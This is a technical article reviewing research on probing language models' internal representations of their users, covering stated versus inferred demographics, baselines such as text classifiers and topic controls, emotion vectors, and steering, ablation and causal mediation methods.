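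Because these probes were not trained on stereotypes, the result suggests that mentioning miso soup moves the model's activations closer to those produced when a user says "I am Asian". This is better evidence that the model is inferring something about the user than a probe trained on stereotyped chats could give. It isn't conclusive, because both kinds of message bring up Asia as a topic.

In another set of conversations, users stated one identity and then mentioned things associated with a different group. Llama's probe predicted the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of these conversations. For white users, non-binary users, and users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, Gemma's probe predicted the stereotyped group more often (56.4% to 74.2% of conversations) than the stated group (23.9% to 39.3%).

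Every one of those readings is wrong by the user's own description, and the error could again lie in either the probe or the model. For gender, Gemma's behaviour suggests that it lies in the model. When users asked for advice or a story, Gemma's answers mentioned the stereotyped gender in 7.8% to 26.3% more cases than they did without the conflicting cues.

The researchers then tried to correct the model by steering it with the probe's weights for the stated group. After steering, the stated group was the most likely completion of "I think the race of this user is", or the equivalent, in more than 77% of conversations. This measure favours the method, because the probe was trained on activations from the end of that sentence. The models' answers to questions also named the stated group more often, but strong steering degraded the answers until they contained only the group's name.

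For users who had not stated an identity, the researchers steered towards "no information" instead. This mostly failed, and answers to the less direct questions mentioned the stereotyped group more often than before. One possible reason is that the examples labelled "no information" were plain greetings. The direction therefore separates a greeting from a stated identity, and may not correspond to withholding judgement after six rounds of hints.

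### The model's own answers as labels

*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, by Holmov, Huang and colleagues, takes its labels from the model. They reason that a model's belief about its user has no external ground truth, because what matters is who the model takes the user to be. They studied Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B on about 58,000 conversations, of which roughly 27,000 were real chats from WildChat and 31,000 were adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak. The 13 attributes include gender, continent, income, and the user's intent, emotional state and trust in AI.

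The method has five steps:

1. After each conversation, ask the model a multiple-choice question about the user and record the probability of each option. Repeat this with at least four layouts, rotating the options so that every value appears under every letter, and average the results. The averages are the labels.
2. Take the activation *h* at the last token of the conversation, which has 4,096 numbers, and multiply it by a matrix *A* to get a vector of 128 numbers, *v* = *Ah*.
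3. Give a second copy of the model the multiple-choice question without the conversation. Multiply *v* by another matrix, *B*, and add the result to the copy's activation.
4. Adjust *A* and *B*, but not the model, so that the copy's answers match the labels. The quantity to minimise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ *b*ᵢ log(*b*ᵢ / *b̂*ᵢ), where *b*ᵢ is the label's probability for option *i* and *b̂*ᵢ is the copy's. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal.
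5. Train linear probes on *v* to predict the option that the label rates most likely.

The rotation in step 1 corrects for models' tendency to favour certain answer letters. Suppose a model would give "benign" 60% and "adversarial" 40%, but always adds 20 points to option A. It gives "benign" 80% when that is option A and 40% when it is option B, and the average is the original 60%. In steps 3 and 4, the copy has no access to the conversation except through the 128 numbers, so any information it gets about the user has to come through them.

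The labels are noisier than the procedure suggests. On average, 72% to 78% of the answers across layouts matched the majority answer, depending on the model. The authors describe this agreement as consistently high, but a model answering a two-option question at random in four layouts would match its own majority answer 69% of the time on average, and four of the 13 attributes have two options. The labels for intent are much more stable, with agreement of 92% to 95%.

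On held-out conversations, probes on the 128-number vector had a macro F1 of 0.66 to 0.68. Ordinary probes on the full activation, trained on the same labels, scored 0.70 to 0.72, and probes on random vectors scored 0.32. Compressing the activation therefore lowers the score slightly, and its advantage is in changing the model's answers.

With labels taken from the model's answers, "female" is the correct reading for the man who was offered dresses if the model's answer is that he is a woman. These labels also partly address the objection that a question can create the belief it asks about, because the probe reads the activation from before the question. If the probe predicts the answer, the information behind the answer was already in that activation, though the model may not yet have inferred the answer from it.

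A revealed belief avoids the question, and Choi and colleagues trained a decoder on such beliefs. But the researcher has to work out what each answer presupposes about the user, and many answers presuppose nothing.

### From stated traits to natural conversations

Holmov and colleagues also compared their labels with self-descriptions. They put a statement such as "I don't have much money" in front of ordinary requests, trained probes to detect the stated trait, and tested those probes on natural conversations. They then took the probes trained on the model's answers and tested them on both the requests with self-descriptions and the natural conversations. The table gives the range of macro F1 across the three models for probes on full activations, where chance is 0.34.

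| Labels used in training | Test on stated traits | Test on natural conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Stated traits | 0.98–0.99 | 0.39–0.43 |
| Model's answers | 0.58–0.72 | 0.70–0.72 |

The paper concludes that the representations produced by stated traits need not match those that arise in natural conversation. The drop from 0.98 to about 0.4 is large, but there are several reasons to interpret it cautiously.

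The first score is inflated. Each value of a trait had only four phrasings, and the researchers held out requests but not phrasings, so the same statements appeared in both the training and test data. The probe could therefore succeed by recognising a few familiar sentences. Some newer datasets are designed to prevent this leakage. For example, the project page *Implicit Personalization* describes SynthPersona, a set of 1,000 synthetic personas whose training and test splits were designed with it in mind.

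The two tests also differ in both their inputs and their labels. The first uses a short statement and a request, labeled with what the user said, while the second uses real chats and jailbreak attempts, labeled with what the model guessed. Even a perfect detector of users' real incomes would lose points on the second test wherever the model guessed wrong. To separate the effects of the two differences, a researcher could score the probe twice on the same real chats, once against survey answers and once against the model's answers.

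The bottom row of the table is evidence against the strongest version of the conclusion. Probes trained on the model's answers score well above chance on stated traits, even though the inputs and the meaning of the labels change there too. They should have failed if stated and inferred traits had nothing in common inside the model. A gender probe trained on the role-played chats, which were far more varied than four phrasings, also worked on Reddit users.

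The directions learned by the probes trained on stated traits transfer badly to new data. F1 can collapse just because all the scores shift up or down together, but such a shift doesn't affect AUC, and these probes' AUC also fell, from 1.00 to about 0.65. The result is a strong reason not to train probes on a handful of stock statements, but a much weaker reason to think that models represent stated and inferred traits separately.

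Whether a model treats groups of users differently can depend on how the user's traits are conveyed. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek et al., 2026) presented the same ten personas to seven models using six cues. Four of the cues were a name or an explicit statement, placed in either the user's message or the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation). The other two were an earlier conversation, written by either a real person or a language model. Across 24 combinations of a task and a trait, the study found significant differences between groups in 1 combination with names in the system prompt, 9 with real people's conversations, and 20 with explicit statements in the user's message. Another cue produced exactly the same differences as real people's conversations in only 2 of those 9 combinations.

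The models' answers nevertheless correlated at 0.91 to 0.96 between cues. The two findings are compatible because the correlation covers all the questions, and the answers depend mostly on the question. For example, a well-paid job gets a higher salary recommendation than a badly paid one whatever the cue.

Weeber and colleagues infer that models don't connect a conversation history to their internal representation of an explicit description. But they measured only the models' answers, and a model could make the same inference about the user from either cue but act on it more after an explicit description. They themselves suggest that models may treat such a description as a request for personalised answers. Each persona had only five earlier conversations per source, and the researchers did not control their topics. Tonneau, Seghal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield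 Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, compared names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels, and also found that the choice of cue changes the conclusions.

### The default user

When a conversation contains little evidence about the user, a model asked to guess the user's traits often gives a default answer. In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) had models infer demographics from questions alone and found that they defaulted to "male" and "white". Tonneau and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B mostly guesses "white" unless the user's race is stated, and Kimi K2.6 defaulted to a young male native speaker.

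Holmov and colleagues found something similar in the activations. Their user vectors all point in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.9. Squaring this shows that about 80% of a vector's squared length is common to all users, leaving about 20% to distinguish one user from another. When they applied their probes to the average vector, they got a male, European, middle-income, apolitical, emotionally neutral user with benign intent. Only the reading for intent was confident, at 0.98. They note that the corpus probably shaped this default. A different mix of chats would give a different average, and an average over these conversations isn't the same as what a model assumes before the user has said anything.

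A default can also come from the probe. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, the age readings for Llama and Gemma unexpectedly drifted towards "child" over several rounds of neutral conversation. The models may have made that guess, since a user who says bread is their favourite food sounds young. But the probes were trained only on introductions, so later messages may have produced activations unlike those in their training data.

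Either way, a raw reading can mislead. Suppose a probe reads "male" for 90 of 100 men and 80 of 100 women. Its accuracy for men is 90%, but being a man raises the chance of a "male" reading by only 10 points more than being a woman does. A default toward "male" would also make a dashboard more accurate for men than for women, as Chen and colleagues' dashboard was.

The remedy is to compare each conversation with a neutral one that lacks the cue, and subtract:

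score(cue) − score(neutral) = *w* · (*h*(cue) − *h*(neutral))

Subtracting one activation's score from the other's cancels the probe's constant *b* and everything the two activations have in common, but any difference in topic remains. Scores are better to subtract than probabilities because a probability that is already high has little room to rise. A move from 95% to 98% "male" is as large a change in score as a move from 50% to 72%.

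*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) applied the idea to five models by matching conversations that contained demographic cues with neutral ones. It found an internal signal that tracked changes in the models' recommendations, with correlations of up to 0.87. The default is still worth reporting alongside the difference, because a user who gives no cues gets answers meant for the default user.

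## Other explanations of a high score

Comparing each conversation with a neutral one removes the probe's default output, but the remaining difference may have nothing to do with a user model. A probe for age could be detecting words that young people use, or subjects they ask about. A probe for anxiety could be responding to an anxious person in the conversation who isn't the user.

### Wording

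The most direct check leaves the language model out. A researcher trains an ordinary text classifier on the same conversations and labels as the probe, and its score on held-out conversations is the *wording floor*. In *How High Is 0.6?*, a preprint from October 2026, Pranjal Garg pairs the floor with a *ceiling*, the best score that any method could reach from the full conversation. The gap between them is the *headroom*, the range in which a probe can show something more than wording. The probe's result is the share of the headroom that it recovers:

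share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A probe scores 0 if it only matches the text classifier and 1 if it reaches the ceiling. The score is negative if the text classifier does better.

The floor is the score a simple classifier reaches from the text alone after training on a few thousand conversations. It understates how much the text reveals, because the text contains every cue about the user and a perfect classifier could reach the ceiling from it. Any score above the floor comes from what the language model adds.

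Well-known probes on Llama-2 can predict the coordinates of places from their names. Garg found that for places around the world, a classifier given only the spelling of the names explains 61% of the variance. The probes explain 88% to 91%, which closes 70% to 77% of the gap between the classifier's score and a perfect score. Within New York City, spelling explains 33% of the variance, while the probes explain 22% with a smaller model and 36% with a larger one, so those scores are not evidence that the model has a map of the city.

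Garg also examined the role-played chats behind Chen and colleagues' dashboard. The text classifier counted words, pairs of words, and runs of two to four characters, giving less weight to those that appear in many conversations. The table compares its accuracy with that of the published probes.

| | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the end of an added sentence about the user | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
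| Probe at the end of the user's message | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Text classifier, whole conversation | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Text classifier, user's words only | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Text classifier, trained and tested on Llama-2-Chat's chats | 0.93 | 0.77 | no data | 0.97 |
| Text classifier, trained on GPT-3.5's chats and tested on Llama-2-Chat's | 0.88 | 0.76 | no data | 0.90 |

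Every probe at the end of an added sentence scored within the text classifier's margin of error, and every probe at the end of the user's message scored below the classifier. The classifier did about as well with the user's words alone, so the assistant's replies added little to its score.

For gender, the rounded figures and a ceiling of 1 give

(0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.02 / 0.08 = 0.25

The paper gives 0.27, from unrounded figures, but either number depends heavily on the floor and the ceiling, which are both uncertain. The 95% interval for the floor runs from 0.89 to 0.94, and the same calculation with those two values gives 0.45 and 0. Garg set the ceiling to 1 because there was no way to estimate it for these chats. If some chats don't reveal the user's gender and the true ceiling is 0.96, the share rises to 0.5. With so little room between the floor and the ceiling, comparing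 the raw scores makes more sense, as Garg recommends.

These accuracies therefore can't establish whether Llama-2-Chat has a user model. A probe could score 0.94 on these chats whether the model represents its user as a woman or only carries forward the words she typed. Garg doesn't claim that the accuracies rule out a user model.

Garg takes the lower floors in the last row as a sign that the classifier partly learned the style of the model that wrote the chats. This fits the results for age and socioeconomic status, where a classifier trained on Llama-2-Chat's own chats scores 5 to 7 points higher on those chats. It fits gender less well, because even that classifier reaches only 0.77. Llama-2-Chat's portrayals of men and women may contain weaker cues or be too few to learn from.

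Whatever the cause, the lower floors leave room for a more informative test. If a gender probe trained only on GPT-3.5's chats scored 0.94 on Llama-2-Chat's, it would recover 75% of the headroom. Chen and colleagues trained on both sources together, so their scores don't measure this transfer. Their test on real Reddit comments comes closer, but Garg's reanalysis covers only the role-played chats, so it is hard to know how well a text classifier would have done on the Reddit comments.

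Comparing a probe with a text classifier trained on the same data can make this kind of transfer much more convincing. In earlier research on truth, probes trained on statements that compared two numbers could tell correct Spanish–English translations from incorrect ones with 97% accuracy. Garg's text classifier, trained on the same number statements, scored 49%, which is chance level. *Reading Between the Prompts* reports the nearest equivalent for user traits, in which probes trained on introductions that stated the user's identity responded to mentions of miso soup. A text classifier trained on those introductions should have almost no basis for making that connection, because they mention no foods or hobbies.

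Researchers can also make a probe's score harder to match by counting words if they keep the wording almost constant and change what it means. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) did this with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They computed vectors for emotions from short stories, then tested them on a message about taking Tylenol for back pain, varying only the dose. The readings changed as the dose went from safe to dangerous. Counting words in stories about frightened people wouldn't teach a classifier which doses are dangerous, so that knowledge must have come from the model.

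### Whether depth rules out wording

Chen and colleagues anticipated the wording explanation and answered that their probes became more accurate in deeper layers. Alain and Bengio's result with a random network already weakens that argument, which has another flaw when the probe reads a single token.

The last token starts with no information about the words before it, so probe accuracy would rise with depth even if the model only collected the user's words in one place. A better test is whether probes on the late layers beat the text classifier, which has all the words from the start. On these chats, they don't beat it by more than the margin of error.

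Late layers can also separate texts when no user is involved. In *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025) gave three chat models statements such as "I am quiet and don't socialize much", each labelled by whether it matched a trait like extraversion. The labels depended only on the statements, yet the activations for matching and non-matching statements differed most in the final third of the 32 layers. The researchers measured this difference along the main directions of variation, not with a probe, so the result is only loosely comparable with that of Chen and colleagues.

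The rise with depth also depends on the task. Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026), in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B to tell which of six emotions a text expressed. When the prompt contained only a tweet and no instruction, accuracy was 49% at the first layer, never exceeded 57%, and ended at 54%. When the prompt also told the model to identify the emotion, accuracy on the same tweets rose with depth from 44% to about 80%. Chen and colleagues' most accurate probes read the end of a sentence about the user's trait, so some of their rise with depth may come from that sentence.

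None of this affects Chen and colleagues' steering experiments, in which adding the directions to the activations changed the chatbot's answers, because Garg's method concerns only what a score can show before anyone intervenes. A probe can score below the floor and still supply a useful direction for steering, as Chen and colleagues' probes at the end of the user's message did.

### Older safeguards

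Since 2019, researchers have used *control tasks* to check whether a probe can learn arbitrary labels. In the original version, each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe that predicts these labels is memorising words, so its success on the real task is weaker evidence of what the model represents.

For user traits, the equivalent is to give each person a random label and keep it across all of that person's conversations. A probe that predicts the label in new conversations from the same people is identifying individuals. Giving each conversation its own random label would not test for this, because no probe, however flawed, could then beat chance on held-out conversations.

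Another check, used by Holmov and colleagues, replaces the activations with random vectors. This shows how high a probe can score from the mix of labels alone. But random vectors carry no information about the words in the text, so the comparison can't show whether a high score comes from wording.

An untrained model with random weights is a better comparison, since its activations still depend on the conversation. If the probe scores no higher on the trained model, training has added nothing that helps the probe. If it scores higher, the trained model may still have learned only to preserve useful words.

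In *conditional probing*, the researcher trains one probe on the text features and another on the text features plus the activations, and reports the gain. Suppose the text classifier and an ordinary probe on the activations each get 92% of users right but make mistakes about different users, and a probe with both inputs gets 97%. If the first two are compared separately, the share of headroom recovered is 0. With conditional probing, the gain is five points, about 63% of the headroom if the ceiling is 100%. This is a fairer test of a model that has discarded some of the wording but added other information.

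Garg applied the method to a model trained on the board game Othello. Adding the model's activations to a record of who had placed each disc did not improve predictions of which squares were black or white. When the labels were instead "mine" and "theirs", relative to the player about to move, adding the activations improved predictions by 18 points. A researcher who had tried only the first set of labels would have concluded that the model did not track how discs change sides.

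### Topic

A text classifier can pick up the topic of a conversation along with its wording. Topic is a separate concern in real conversations because people choose what to ask about, and their choices vary with age, location and other traits. Neplenbroek and colleagues note, for example, that younger users in PRISM are more likely to discuss job searches. A probe that detects talk of job searches would therefore predict age somewhat better than chance.

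Their probes on real conversations had two baselines, random guessing and always naming the most common group. For each trait, the probe beat both baselines at one or more layers, except for education in PRISM when it had to choose between all the levels. The probes did best on proficiency in English, which shows directly in the writing. Neither baseline uses the conversation, so beating them doesn't show that a probe reads anything beyond topic and wording.

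The low scores are ambiguous too. A high floor leaves little headroom in role-played chats, and a low ceiling can do the same in real ones. Garg demonstrates this with small models trained to combine the results of several scientific studies. On a new kind of data, a probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling, which Garg could calculate exactly for this task, also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The share of the headroom recovered rose from 78% to 82%, although the lower score alone would suggest a worse representation. A lower ceiling may also explain part of the drop in scores from role-played users to real ones, as Kimi K2.6's poor results on PRISM suggest.

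Neplenbroek and colleagues tested whether topic explained the models' advice, though not whether it explained the probes' scores. They added questions to the end of each conversation, 50 from each of five domains, including what salary the user should ask for. They then compared pairs of PRISM users by whether the two shared a demographic group and whether they shared a topic. The table gives the average difference between the salaries Gemma recommended to the two users in a pair.

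| | Same group | Different group |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,483 | $1,508 |
| Different topic | $1,677 | $1,681 |

The gap between the salaries advised for two users is $173 to $194 larger when their topics differ and $4 to $25 larger when their groups differ. Most of the gap remains when topic and group are both the same, perhaps partly because PRISM has only 22 broad topics. In a regression on many features of the conversations, topic was generally the best predictor of the advice. For example, talk of luxury travel was associated with higher salaries and talk of job searches with lower ones.

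The researchers describe topics as proxies for demographic groups "to some extent". Including topic in the regression reduced the influence of the demographic features by a median of 15%, so the measured topics account for only a small part of that influence.

They also think it unlikely that the models' guesses about users are the main cause of differences in advice. This is harder to establish because the regression includes the age users reported, not the age the model would guess. Suppose a model assumes that anyone looking for a job is young, and recommends lower salaries to young people. Topic would then predict the advice better than real age does, even though the model's guess about age led to the advice. The same difficulty arises with the spelling of "color", which may affect the answer directly or through what the model infers about the user. Adding the model's guess to the regression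 would help separate the two effects.

The simplest way to check whether a probe only detects topic is to compare users who ask about the same topic. Suppose 70 of 100 young users and 30 of 100 older users ask about jobs. A probe that only detects job talk classifies 70% of the users correctly. Among users who ask about jobs, it gives young and old the same reading, so its AUC is 0.5. A probe that still separates the two age groups there must be using something besides job talk.

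A cruder option is to remove from a vector the directions along which ordinary text varies most. Sofroniew and colleagues did this with their emotion vectors, removing enough directions to explain half the variance in emotionally neutral transcripts. This made the readings less noisy but didn't change the main findings. However, it can remove an effect of topic only if the neutral transcripts vary in topic in the same way, and the researchers acknowledge that their vectors probably still reflect some incidental features of the training stories.

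### The wrong speaker

A probe can detect an emotion correctly and still mislead if the emotion isn't the user's. Sofroniew and colleagues computed their emotion vectors from stories about characters, with 1,200 stories for each of 171 emotions, so nothing in the method links a vector to the user of a chatbot.

In a second test with Tylenol, the user reports feeling great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg and asks for help getting more. In the late layers, the "terrified" reading is higher for the larger dose, even at tokens within the user's message. The user has expressed no fear, so the researchers interpret the reading as the model's assessment of the situation. A dashboard that used this vector to show the user's mood would be wrong.

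The choice of token also affects whose emotion the vector measures. The researchers wrote eight messages that called for a reply in a different emotional tone from the user's, such as one from a user who had put all of his retirement savings into a cryptocurrency. They took readings at the end of each message and at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply. The two sets of readings correlated at only 0.11, and the "loving" reading rose at the colon every time. Readings during the reply correlated at 0.87 with those at the colon and at 0.59 with those at the end of the message. For emotions, then, a reading at the colon mostly reflects the tone of the coming reply rather than what the model has concluded about the user.

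People mentioned in the conversation also affect the readings. In 16 scenarios, two people felt different emotions, and a later sentence referred back to both. When the text returned to one person, that person's emotion became active again in the later layers, while the other person's stayed low. If a user writes about her own calm and her friend's panic, the reading at a given token may therefore depend on which of them the text has just mentioned.

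The researchers also looked for a direction that tracks a speaker's emotion throughout a conversation. They trained a probe on five kinds of dialogue, including some in which a character hid the emotion or talked about something else. On held-out cases, it identified the right emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with 7% by chance. But on ordinary documents, the passages that scored highest had little emotional content. The researchers suspect that the probe had learned quirks of its training data. They suggest that if the model keeps a lasting record of a speaker's emotion, the record may not be linear, or the model may retrieve it from earlier tokens only when the emotion is relevant.

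The researchers had more success with dialogues in which the two speakers' emotions varied independently. They found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had distinct representations for the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's. An online summary of the paper, *anthropic emotions 2026*, describes the two as nearly orthogonal, so moving along one direction barely changes the reading on the other. The distinction resembles the one between "mine" and "theirs" in Othello. If the model uses this distinction, no single direction always represents the user's emotion. A "present speaker" direction would represent the user's emotion during the user's turn and the assistant's during the reply.

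Asking the model whose emotion it is doesn't resolve the problem. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, had eight chat models rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were after each turn of a conversation and, in separate runs, how the user seemed. The relationship between the ratings and the probes changed little when the question was about the user. The ratings didn't distinguish well between emotions either. In only 9 of the 32 combinations of model and state was the rating most strongly associated with the probe for the same state.

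### The same words, different speakers

A better test keeps the words the same and changes only whom they describe. *Attributions of Mind to Humans and AI*, Metzgar's slides on research at Princeton, reports a similar experiment. Llama-2-13B-Chat talked for five turns with another copy of itself. Its instructions gave its partner's name and described the partner as "a human" or "an AI". A control version used the same phrases as a meaningless code word for the session.

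Metzgar trained probes on 2,000 conversations of each version, at the token where the model was about to respond. In the partner version, the probes beat chance at all 41 layers, and the best reached 79.5%. In the code-word version, they didn't beat chance at any layer, and the best reached 55%. So for a probe to succeed, the words "a human" in the instructions have to describe the partner, not just appear.

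This is good evidence against the simplest version of the wording explanation, but the control isn't perfect. The partners also had different names, such as Gregory and ChatGPT, while the code words had none. More importantly, the model wrote differently to the two kinds of partner. Its replies differed significantly on 17 of 23 measures, including the number of questions, while the code words made no significant difference to any measure. By the end of a conversation, the probe could have been detecting the style of the model's replies. A text classifier trained on the conversations without the instructions would show how well that style predicts the kind of partner.

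A stricter design would also make the wording floor useless. Suppose a user pastes in two notes about an operation, A and B, one worried and one calm. After a neutral sentence, she says which note is hers and which is her sister's. This example has four versions, and different kinds of probe would give different readings.

| Note A | Note B | User wrote | Probe for the user's worry | Probe for anyone's worry | Probe for the latest feeling |
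|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | Calm | A | High | High | Low |
| Worried | Calm | B | Low | High | Low |
| Calm | Worried | A | Low | High | High |
| Calm | Worried | B | High | High | High |

All four versions contain the same notes. Neither the order of the notes nor the letter that the user names is enough alone to tell whether she is worried, so a classifier that adds up weights for words and short phrases can't score above 50%. The answer is always clear from the full text, so the highest possible score is 100%. A more flexible classifier could learn the rule from these examples, so the researcher should train both the classifier and the probe on other conversations.

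To test whether a probe measures something about the user or about the assistant, the researcher can swap their lines, so that the user says a worried sentence in one chat and the assistant says it in another. Beliefs can be swapped in the same way. Suppose a user thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia and her brother thinks it is Canberra, and a second version swaps their views. The probe's reading should change between versions if it measures what the user believes, but not if it measures what is true or what the model itself would answer.

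## Testing whether the model uses the direction

To find out whether the model uses what a probe reads, a researcher has to change something, most easily the conversation, and see whether the model's answers change.

In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field took requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters from real chats. GPT-4 rewrote each request twice, once with phrasing more common among women, such as "maybe" and "isn't it?", and once with more direct phrasing that is more common among men. They then told the model to sign off with a common male or female name. Probes on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct identified the phrasing with 98.8% accuracy and the gender of the name with at most 71.7%, where chance is 50%.

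The table gives the average reading ease of the job applications that the model wrote, on a scale where higher scores mean easier text.

| | Woman's name | Man's name |
|---|---|---|
| Phrasing more common among women | 34.15 | 34.35 |
| Phrasing more common among men | 31.02 | 30.36 |

Changing the phrasing moved the score by 3 to 4 points, while changing the name moved it by less than 1. The name had no significant effect on any of the six measures of length and complexity for any of the three kinds of document.

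The result is a useful warning about probes, though the evidence is less direct than it looks. The paper's results come from GPT-4 unless otherwise stated, and no other model is named for the sign-off experiment. The probes were run on Llama, so the experiment probably compares one model's representations with another model's behaviour. The names also came from a short list, so the probe may have learned to recognise individual names instead of gender. And a person who asks for a letter signed "Mary" may be writing it for someone else.

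To test a particular direction, the researcher has to change the activations instead of the text.

### Steering and ablation

*Steering* adds a multiple of a unit vector *v* to an activation *h*:

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

The number *α* sets the strength, and a negative *α* pushes the other way. *Ablation* subtracts the part of the activation that lies along *v*:

*h*′ = *h* − (*v* · *h*)*v*

In the earlier worked example, *v* was (0.894, −0.447) and pointed from novice to expert. A new message with activation (2.6, 2.1) scored above the threshold of 0.671. The table shows both operations applied to that message.

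| Operation | Activation | Score | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2.6, 2.1) | 1.386 | Expert |
| Steering with *α* = −2 | (0.81, 2.99) | −0.614 | Novice |
| Ablation | (1.36, 2.72) | 0 | Novice |

Steering lowered the score by exactly 2 because *v* · (*h* + *αv*) = *v* · *h* + *α* for any unit vector *v*. A random unit vector would change its own score by the same amount. So if a researcher steers a chatbot towards "novice" and the dashboard then displays "novice", she has learned nothing about the model. A probe at a later layer isn't much better evidence, because each layer adds to the residual stream, and the steering vector stays in it unless a later layer cancels it. The evidence has to come from the model's behaviour, such as starting to explain a technical term that it would otherwise have used without comment.

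Ablation has a trap of its own. It gives every user a score of 0, which removes all differences between users along *v*, but 0 isn't necessarily neutral. Novices in the example average −0.447 and experts average 1.789, so ablation makes everyone look much more like a novice. If the model then explains every term, the researcher may conclude that it has lost track of expertise when she has in fact told it that all users are beginners. Setting every score to the midpoint avoids this:

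*h*′ = *h* − (*v* · *h* − 0.671)*v*

Steering tests whether a direction can change the model's answers, and ablation tests whether the answers depend on it. Steering along a direction can change the answers even when ablating it does not. If the model represents expertise along two directions, removing one may not change its answers. If the researcher ablates the direction only at the last token, later layers can use attention to recover the information from the user's earlier words.

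### Causal mediation

Neither operation measures how much of a cue's ordinary effect passes through the direction. *Causal mediation analysis* does, by combining one conversation with the internal reading from another. Let *Y*(*x*, *m*) be the output when the conversation is *x* and the score along the direction is *m*. Let *x* be 1 for a conversation with the cue and 0 for a neutral one, and let *M*(*x*) be the score that conversation *x* produces on its own. Then

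total effect = *Y*(1, *M*(1)) − *Y*(0, *M*(0))

indirect effect = *Y*(0, *M*(1)) − *Y*(0, *M*(0))

direct effect = *Y*(1, *M*(0)) − *Y*(0, *M*(0))

The indirect effect is the effect a cue in the conversation has through the direction, and the direct effect is the effect it has by other routes. Suppose a model quotes a price in euros 10% of the time after a neutral conversation and 80% of the time after a mention of the Eiffel Tower, a total effect of 70 points. Giving the neutral conversation the Eiffel Tower conversation's score on the direction raises the rate from 10% to 50%, so the indirect effect is 40 points. Giving the Eiffel Tower conversation the neutral score lowers its rate to 30%, which is still 20 points above the neutral conversation's 10%, so the direct effect is 20 points.

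These add up to 60 points, 10 short of the total, because the words and the score have an extra effect when they occur together. The direction's share of the total therefore depends on how it is measured. Adding the score to the neutral conversation accounts for 40 of the 70 points (57%), while removing it from the Eiffel Tower conversation accounts for 50 (71%).

In a linear model, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. *A Comprehensive Guide to Explainable AI* (2024) gives an example with synthetic data in which the indirect effect is 0.2946 and the direct effect is 0.4192, so the mediator accounts for 0.2946 / 0.7138, or about 41%, of the total. The guide lists non-additive effects as a difficulty for deep networks, which include language models.

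Researchers often use *activation patching*, which replaces the whole activation instead of only its component along one direction. Van Koevering and Field gave Llama a request in the phrasing more common among women and, one layer at a time, replaced its activations with those for the same request in the other phrasing. They measured the change in the model's next-token probabilities by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which was between 6.4 and 6.6 in the first eight layers and still 5.4 at layer 22.

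They take this as evidence that the early layers matter most for the effect of phrasing. But the effect is large at every layer they report, and a whole activation contains everything the model has computed about the text so far, including the specific wording of the request. Patching in activations from an unrelated request would show how much of the effect is related to gendered phrasing.

### Better readers and worse levers

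For each of the four traits in their dashboard study, Chen and colleagues steered Llama-2-Chat-13B while it answered 30 questions, and GPT-4 judged whether the answers had changed as intended. The success rate ranged from 0.93 to 1.00 across traits with vectors from the end of the user's message, and from 0.80 to 0.93 with vectors from the end of the added sentence about the user.

These high success rates are the study's best evidence that the directions are related to how the chatbot treats people. The differences between the two kinds of vector are less certain. The 95% interval is about 0.63 to 0.90 for 24 questions out of 30 (a rate of 0.80) and about 0.79 to 0.98 for 28 out of 30, so the two intervals overlap. Still, the vectors from the user's message did at least as well on every trait, since their worst result equals the best result with the other kind.

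The probes at the end of the added sentence were more accurate, but their directions were less effective for changing the model's behaviour. A direction can accurately track information about the user even if the model doesn't use that direction to produce its answers.

The worked example shows one way that a probe that separates novices from experts better can be less effective for steering. Logistic regression gave the direction (0.124, −0.992), which relies mainly on the second number because the first is noisy. Suppose the model's later layers use only the first number to set the amount of jargon in the answer. Steering by one unit along the difference of means, (0.894, −0.447), raises that number by 0.894, while steering by one unit along the logistic direction raises it by 0.124. The logistic direction would therefore need about seven times the strength to have the same effect on the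 answer.

Chen and colleagues fitted both vectors in the same way, so the difference must come from the token. They attribute it to the users' messages involving more varied tasks, which seems plausible. At the end of "I think the gender of this user is", the model is about to produce a word such as "female". A direction that promotes that word could predict gender very accurately but have little effect on a packing list.

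In *What Kind of User Are You?* (2025), Chen and colleagues extended the work to several open-weight chatbots and framed it as a two-step mediation analysis. They first measured how user attributes in the text changed the probe's reading, including when they deleted a single word from the user's message. Then, for 120 requests, they moved the activations along the probe's direction and measured how the answers changed. They report that moving the activations had the same effects as putting the information about the user into the prompt. When they gradually raised the reading for socioeconomic status, the prices of the items the chatbot suggested also rose gradually.

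The gradual change in price is hard to explain as general disruption, since there is no reason damaged answers would get steadily more expensive. But measuring the cue's effect on the score and the score's effect on the suggestions separately doesn't show how much of the cue's ordinary effect goes through the direction. Suppose a mention of food stamps moves the score by 1, but the researchers have to move it by 8 before the suggestions get cheaper. Both measurements would show an effect, yet the direction would explain little of what happens when a real user mentions food stamps. To test this, the researchers would need to leave the cue in the text, return the score to its neutral value, and check whether the suggestions go back to normal.

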